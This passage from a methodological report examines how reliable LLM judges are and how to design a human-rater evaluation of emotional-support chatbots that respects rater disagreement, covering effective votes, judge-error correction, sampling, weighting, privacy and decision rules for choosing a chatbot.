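Treating samples from one model as separate people can make a result look far more reliable than it is. In the earlier generalizability analysis example, real differences between systems accounted for a variance of 0.02, and raters' tastes for particular systems accounted for 0.06. With unlimited items, 50 people would give a coefficient of 0.94. Fifty samples from one model share one set of tastes, so if those tastes are as individual as a person's, the coefficient would be 0.25.

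Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it contradicted the human majority, and measured how strongly the models' errors correlated. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

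$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset it was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Kohli gives figures of 4.0 to 5.8 for human raters on the three datasets in the study. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 9% of those they contradicted the majority of the 100 people.

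New prompts add even less than new models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels and found them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families.

### Predicting one participant's rating

OvertonBench's automated version attempts something harder than predicting an average. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how far each participant would feel represented by a reply, on the same scale from 1 to 5 that the participants had used. The prompt contained the participant's own written view and that person's ratings of the seven other replies to the same question. The team tested this on the 15 political questions and compared it with two simple guesses:

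| Method | Average error, in points | Rank correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The person's average rating of the other seven replies | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The person's rating of the most similar reply | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Gemini beat both, but it beat a simple average by only 0.04 points. Most of its accuracy seems to come from knowing how the same person rated other replies. In a pilot with 250 ratings, Gemini's average error was 0.59 when it was given those ratings, 1.05 when it was given only the person's written view, and 1.38 when it was given only age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. So the method can extend an existing human panel to new replies, but it can't replace the panel, because a new question would need new participants.

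The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores for the eight systems. The team replaced one system's human ratings with predictions, ranked all eight again, repeated this for each system in turn, and averaged the eight correlations. In every run, the other seven systems kept their human ratings, so their order relative to each other could not change. Placing the replaced system at random each time would still have given an average of about 0.84.

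A stricter test ranks all eight systems by their predicted scores and compares that order with the human ranking. The published figures give a correlation of 0.26, which a random order would equal or beat about a quarter of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by predicted score but seventh by human ratings. The correlation is low partly because the human ranking is mostly chance, since only two of the eight systems differed significantly from the average on these questions.

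Even a perfect ranking would not show that a judge understands each group. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate two systems, and a judge predicts their ratings:

| | System X, actual | System X, predicted | System Y, actual | System Y, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

The judge gets both averages and the ranking right, but it misidentifies which group prefers System X. A developer who relied on it would conclude that System X represents Group 2, which actually rated it 2.

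Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether Gemini's errors were larger for some people than for others. They found no clear difference by sex or ethnicity and a small one by political party. But the check measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it would miss a judge that overestimated one party's ratings and underestimated another's by the same amount. It also compared demographic groups, whereas the benchmark's score depends on groups of people who share a viewpoint.

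### Screening and correcting with a human sample

Model judges are most useful where mistakes do little harm and a later check can catch them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a developer with many versions of a model could score them all automatically, keep the best four to six, and pay for human ratings of only those. In their data, the predicted top four included three of the four that human raters ranked highest, while a random choice would include two on average. That is a modest gain, though screening should work better when the candidates differ more. The main danger is dropping a good version without noticing, so it makes sense to have people rate a few of the rejected versions too.

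A human sample can also correct a judge's average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of replies the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the share of truly acceptable replies it accepts, and $q_0$ is the share of unacceptable replies it rejects. People label a sample of replies to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a chatbot's jokes, and the sample gives $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$. The corrected share of acceptable jokes is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. In a thousand jokes, the judge would accept 450 of the 500 acceptable ones and 150 of the 500 unacceptable ones, for a total of 600, or the 60% observed.

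The correction adds uncertainty. With 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% margin of error would be about nine points, even if the judge rated a million jokes. Using only human ratings of 200 randomly chosen jokes would have given a margin of about seven points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected figure improves on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

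The correction also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates in the human sample as in the full test. If the judge favours long replies and a new chatbot writes longer ones than those in the sample, the error rates measured on the sample no longer apply. The judge must also do better than chance at matching the ratings of the people whose judgments matter. Against a panel like SummEval's crowdworkers, $q_0+q_1$ would be close to 1, so the formula would divide by almost zero and the result would be meaningless.

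Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each label or have already settled their differences. When people still disagree, a developer could label each reply in the sample with the rating of one randomly chosen person. If the sample is drawn at random from the full test, the corrected figure then estimates the average share of people who would accept a reply. Separate samples rated by two groups would give a figure for each group. But each figure is still an average over many replies, and measuring how much people disagree about a particular reply requires several human ratings of it.

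## What would an evaluation that respects differences between raters need to include?

Collecting several human ratings of every reply is expensive, and careless planning can waste them. Suppose a charity is choosing one of four chatbots, A, B, C and D, to answer people who write in for emotional support. It asks raters whether the replies are supportive. Each item is one written request, which raters see with a reply from each chatbot.

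Each step of the plan tests something that a simple score would take for granted:

| Step | Assumption it tests | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Define "supportive" | The score measures what the charity cares about | A written definition and questions about its parts |
| Choose a population and sample it | The panel can speak for the people in the claim | Raters' traits and each group's share of the population |
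| Interview a pilot group | Everyone reads the question alike | People's explanations of their ratings |
| Accept more than one answer | Each reply has one right answer | Every answer that a rater finds reasonable |
| Repeat some items | A rating reflects a lasting judgement | Two ratings by the same person, days apart |
| Give each rater a code | Raters are interchangeable | All of a rater's answers, linked together |
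| Show each rater all four replies | Scores differ because the chatbots differ | Complete sets of four ratings |

### What "supportive" means

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured three things a supportive reply can do. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them, the reply can soothe ("That sounds lonely"), reframe ("Could she have been exhausted?") or endorse the writer's view ("She obviously doesn't value you").

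The team had GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts as a close friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed the writer's view more and reframed it less, while as a therapist it did the opposite. Yet 94 US adults, who each read the replies to one post, found the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a 0–4 scale). The differences in behaviour were modest, which may partly explain the similar ratings, but a single question about helpfulness would not have revealed them.

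Single questions are common in this area. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of empathy and found that 14 used unvalidated measures, such as a single home-made rating scale. The charity could ask one main question, "Would this reply be supportive to the person who wrote the message?", and separately ask whether the reply comforts the writer, offers another view, and agrees with the writer's account.

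The purpose of an evaluation also limits what the charity can claim from it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that a model can behave differently when a developer changes its instructions or tools. Chi's team changed only a short instruction about the model's role. The charity should therefore test each chatbot with the instructions it plans to use. It should also claim only to have measured first replies, since a chatbot that starts well may go wrong ten messages later.

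### Whose judgement the result represents

The charity picks adults in its own country who have asked a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. These raters will judge replies to strangers, so the result will show what they think would support someone else. Only the people who wrote the requests could report how supported they felt. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support dialogues, has the same limit. It measures whether replies sound empathic to raters, which the paper notes may differ from how supported the recipient feels.

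Age is probably the first trait to balance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare pairs from 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the age gap may come from older and younger people talking about different things. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also found that age was strongly linked to ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, which are closer to the charity's subject.

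In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between actions in various scenarios, and every demographic group chose the actions that expressed a given trait about equally often. But groups with equal averages could still have made opposite choices in particular scenarios, as in the earlier examples.

An evaluation needs to recruit extra raters from small groups, then weight each group's ratings by its share of the population. Suppose the charity recruits 30 of its 150 raters from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If 40% of that group and 70% of everyone else approve of a chatbot's replies, the raw approval rate is 64%, but the weighted estimate for the population is 68.5%.

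### Interviews before ratings

About 15 people from the same population could rate a few replies aloud and explain each answer. If several take "supportive" to mean "on the writer's side", they will give higher ratings to replies that endorse the writer's view. The charity should then reword the question and try it on new people. Petrova's team used factor analysis in a pilot study to find which qualities affected people's preferences, but statistics can't replace these interviews.

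### The rating task

For the main question, raters choose "yes", "no", "either answer is reasonable" or "I can't judge". The third option records a response set of both answers with one click. After rating all four replies, raters pick the best or declare a tie, since people often have no preference. In Petrova and colleagues' comparisons, participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner.

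Raters can compare replies more easily when they see them together. According to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), people tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathic, although many of those replies were written to differ in empathy. But a mediocre reply may look good beside three bad ones, so this design is better for ranking the four chatbots than for showing whether any of them is good enough. The charity should shuffle the order of the replies, and could give some raters one reply at a time to measure the effect of showing them together.

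With 200 items, 30 raters per item and four chatbots, the charity needs 24,000 ratings. If 150 people share the work equally, each rates all four chatbots on 40 items, giving 160 ratings. If the charity assigns items at random, two raters will have eight items in common on average. Splitting the items into five fixed batches would leave raters in different batches with no items in common, and correcting for differences in rater severity requires that overlap.

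Repeating 10% of the items adds 2,400 ratings, or 16 per person. That is within the 15 to 20 repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for consistency checks, but the 16 come from only four requests, so one misread message could affect four of them. The repeats are better for estimating how noisy the whole panel is than for deciding whom to exclude. With the codes, analysts can match the repeats and count one person's 160 ratings as one person's view. Pandita and colleagues found that ignoring these links between ratings can make a budget look sufficient when it isn't.

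### What a cheaper version can establish

A smaller evaluation could use 100 items and 60 raters, with 12 raters per item. The costs below assume that each rating takes a minute and that raters earn $15 an hour, the rate Li and colleagues paid for PluriHarms. They exclude platform fees, interviews, experts and analysis.

| | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, plus repeats | 24,000 + 2,400 | 4,800 + 480 |
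| Pay for raters | $6,600 | $1,320 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Margin of error for a chatbot's approval rate | 3 points | 5 points |
| The same, within a group that makes up 13% of the panel | 9 points | 17 points |
| Margin of error for one reply with 60% approval | 18 points | 28 points |

The coefficients use the same invented variances as the earlier generalizability example, adjusted because each rater sees only some of the items. The margins for approval rates assume that raters' approval rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and don't include uncertainty from the choice of items.

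A fifth of the money is still enough to produce a fairly dependable overall ranking, but not to usefully measure disagreement about a particular reply or the opinion of a small group. A charity with $1,320 should therefore publish the ranking and the overall spread of opinion, and make no claims about small groups.

Cutting too many raters would do more damage, because extra items can't make up for missing raters. Six people each rating all 200 items would also produce 4,800 ratings, but the coefficient would fall to 0.65. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similar limit for training models on human preferences.

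### When disagreement is informative

Once the ratings are in, the charity has to decide what the disagreements are worth. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers often suppress disagreement that could have improved their systems. They give four reasons why it can add knowledge:

- People with different backgrounds notice different things, which helps most with complex or uncertain tasks and those that need local knowledge.
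- People who have worked with others to understand and resist a form of oppression may recognise it better. Philosophers call this achievement a standpoint.
- People who expect a challenge give reasons and look for evidence.
- Disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to be less confident.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner reads her messages every night, and it replies that he is probably just worried about her. Of 30 raters, 21 call the reply supportive. The other nine object, and several explain that they have seen this behaviour turn into control. A majority vote would discard their answers, which may be the best informed.

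Recruiting more women would not reliably add this knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give someone a standpoint, and that people outside the group can acquire one. They recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups. That makes sense, but people recruited through an advocacy group may hold opinions that are unusual among the people it represents. The charity could recruit 15 people through organisations that help victims of domestic abuse, and report their ratings separately from those of the 150.

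The framework only partly supports keeping every rating. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that the benefits come mainly from people responding to one another, which raters working alone can't do. But discussion also makes ratings less independent, and some people may give in to the majority. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a good compromise. Raters first worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, under instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank. The charity could do something similar on a small scale by showing raters anonymous reasons from both sides for the 20 most divided items and asking them to rate again. If it keeps the ratings from both rounds, readers can see which disagreements remained.

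An evaluation can collect raters' reasons without holding a meeting. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images that includes 5,372 written comments alongside 31,980 responses.

Preserving disagreement also costs money, can make careless answers look like considered views, and can feed stereotypes when differences between groups are published. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that not every minority position should be preserved, and that giving outliers equal space when a consensus is well justified would exaggerate their importance. Most of these objections concern how much a rating should count. Once someone has given a rating, storing it costs almost nothing, and the charity can exclude it from the score for a stated reason. Privacy is the main reason not to publish it.

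### Factual errors, expertise and danger

**Factual errors.** Suppose a warm reply says it is always safe to stop taking antidepressants suddenly. Thirty raters may honestly find it supportive, and their ratings are good evidence about its tone but not about whether the advice is true. The charity needs people who know the subject to check accuracy separately, and it should not send a reply that fails, whatever its approval rate. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that specialists can disagree for good reasons even on factual questions, so several should check the difficult cases and explain their answers.

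**Expert knowledge.** Untrained raters may enjoy a reply without noticing that it reinforces a one-sided account. In a study by Chi and colleagues, a majority of about three lay raters caught only 18 of 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Lay raters may also be more generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication.

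This is a reason to add experts, but not to treat their judgments as a gold label. The two clinical raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (weighted kappa 0.40, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.64), and the 60% excludes every case on which they differed. Chi's team also notes that taking someone's side can be right when others have treated that person unfairly, and the study did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. The charity should ask lay raters how a reply comes across and trained raters what it does, then report both.

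**Views that endanger others.** A man tells a chatbot that he wants to frighten his former wife, and it encourages him. Some raters might call the reply supportive, and for him it may be, but his former wife has no say in that judgement. The charity should keep the ratings, because they show how often people approve of such replies, but a rule against encouraging violence should override them. It should write the rule before collecting any data and name the harm it prevents, because a vague ban on "dangerous views" would let the charity dismiss any opinion it disliked.

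### What to publish

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for claims about pluralism: state the goal, the reference population, how the judgements and the model's answers were obtained, and which metric tests the claim. For the charity, a full report would contain:

- the share of raters who gave each of the four answers, for every reply;
- each group's approval rate for every chatbot, with its size and margin of error;
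- how much raters differed in severity and in their preferences among the chatbots, and how often their repeated ratings matched;
- the ranking on many random panels drawn from the 150 raters, and under several aggregation rules;
- the individual ratings with random codes, and a list of exclusions with reasons.

Replacing raters' names with random codes doesn't guarantee anonymity. Three age bands, two genders, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 72 combinations, or about two raters for each. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part might find that person's row and read 160 answers about grief, abuse and depression. PluriHarms has anonymised ratings along with raters' demographic and psychological traits, and Li's team warns that its findings could help people profile or stereotype others.

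The charity could publish the ratings with only the raters' age bands, and let researchers apply for the full data if they agree not to identify anyone. Outsiders would then have to apply before studying, say, older women from one ethnic group. The charity would also need to check written comments by hand, because people reveal things about themselves in them. The people who wrote the requests deserve protection too. Chi's team treated public Reddit posts as sensitive and reported only aggregate results, so outsiders can't rate the same items again. Volunteers could avoid this problem by writing requests for publication, though these may be less realistic.

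### From a distribution to a decision

The charity can use only one chatbot. In the invented results below, Group 1 is 80% of the population and Group 2 is 20%. The last column shows the share of a chatbot's replies that most of the population would approve.

| Chatbot | Group 1 approval | Group 2 approval | Population average | Average if the groups count equally | Less satisfied group | Replies with majority approval |
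|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | **72%** | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| B | 72% | 66% | 71% | 69% | **66%** | 85% |
| C | 70% | 64% | 69% | 67% | 64% | **96%** |
| D | 54% | 90% | 61% | **72%** | 54% | 70% |

Each chatbot wins under one of the rules. A suits a charity that wants to please as many people as possible, although its one-point lead over B is well within the margin of error. B suits a charity that wants no group to fare badly, and C suits one that wants few replies that most people dislike. D would win if the charity recruited equal numbers from both groups and forgot to weight them, but a charity that mainly served Group 2 could also choose D deliberately.

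The ratings can't determine which rule is right. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and the decision requires a reason from outside the data. Emotional support seems a good case for B, since a person in distress gains nothing from the chatbot suiting most other people. The charity should announce its rule before seeing the results, so that it can't choose a favourite chatbot first and then find a rule to match.

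Decisions about single replies need a threshold. Suppose the chatbot drafts a reply, and the charity can send it or pass the request to a volunteer. Let $p$ be the share of people who would find the draft unsupportive, and suppose that sending a reply that the writer finds unsupportive is $L$ times as bad as holding back one that would have helped. Holding the draft back is better when $pL > 1-p$, which means

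$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a bad reply is four times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 20%. This treats $p$ as the chance that the writer would object, so it works only if the raters resemble the people who write in.

The rule also needs a way to count raters who accept both answers. If 20 of 30 raters say "yes", four say "no" and six find either answer reasonable, the share who might object is 13% if those six are not counted as possible objectors and 33% if they are. The charity would send the reply in the first case and hold it back in the second. With 30 raters, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so close cases need more raters or a person's judgement.

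The charity can still publish the distribution along with its rule and decision, for example: "20 raters said 'yes', 4 said 'no' and 6 said 'either'. We hold a reply back if more than 20% of raters say 'no' or 'either', so we held this one back." A reader who thinks the rule is too cautious can apply a different one to the same numbers.

### What existing datasets already provide

Several recent datasets meet some of these requirements:

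| Dataset | What it offers | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HEART | 300 emotional-support dialogues, with replies from people and 16 models to each | A representative panel (15 raters, five per pair), ties, results by user group |
| Chi and colleagues | Three replies to each post, questions about specific behaviour, lay and trained raters | Enough posts per lay rater (one each) to estimate severity |
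| Petrova and colleagues | A large sample weighted to census data, ties, results by group | Shared items, since everyone chose a topic |
| PluriHarms | 100 people who each rated all 150 prompts, with their traits | Chatbot replies, planned repeats, raters outside the US |
| DIVE | About 32 responses per item from 30 demographic groups, with comments | Chatbot replies |
| *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* | Ten raters per scenario, about 23,000 ratings | Enough raters per scenario to compare groups |

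*HEART* is closest in subject, but its main result is a single ranking of systems, and its raters had to choose the better of two replies even when both seemed equally good. One author works for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranks second. That is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the ranking with another panel, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

To do that, a research team could build on HEART, which describes plans to release its dialogues, replies and anonymised judgements. If 150 people from a stated population each rated four of the systems on 40 of the 300 dialogues, each dialogue would have 20 raters. The study would allow ties, repeat some items and give each rater a code, and it would cost the same as the charity's full version.
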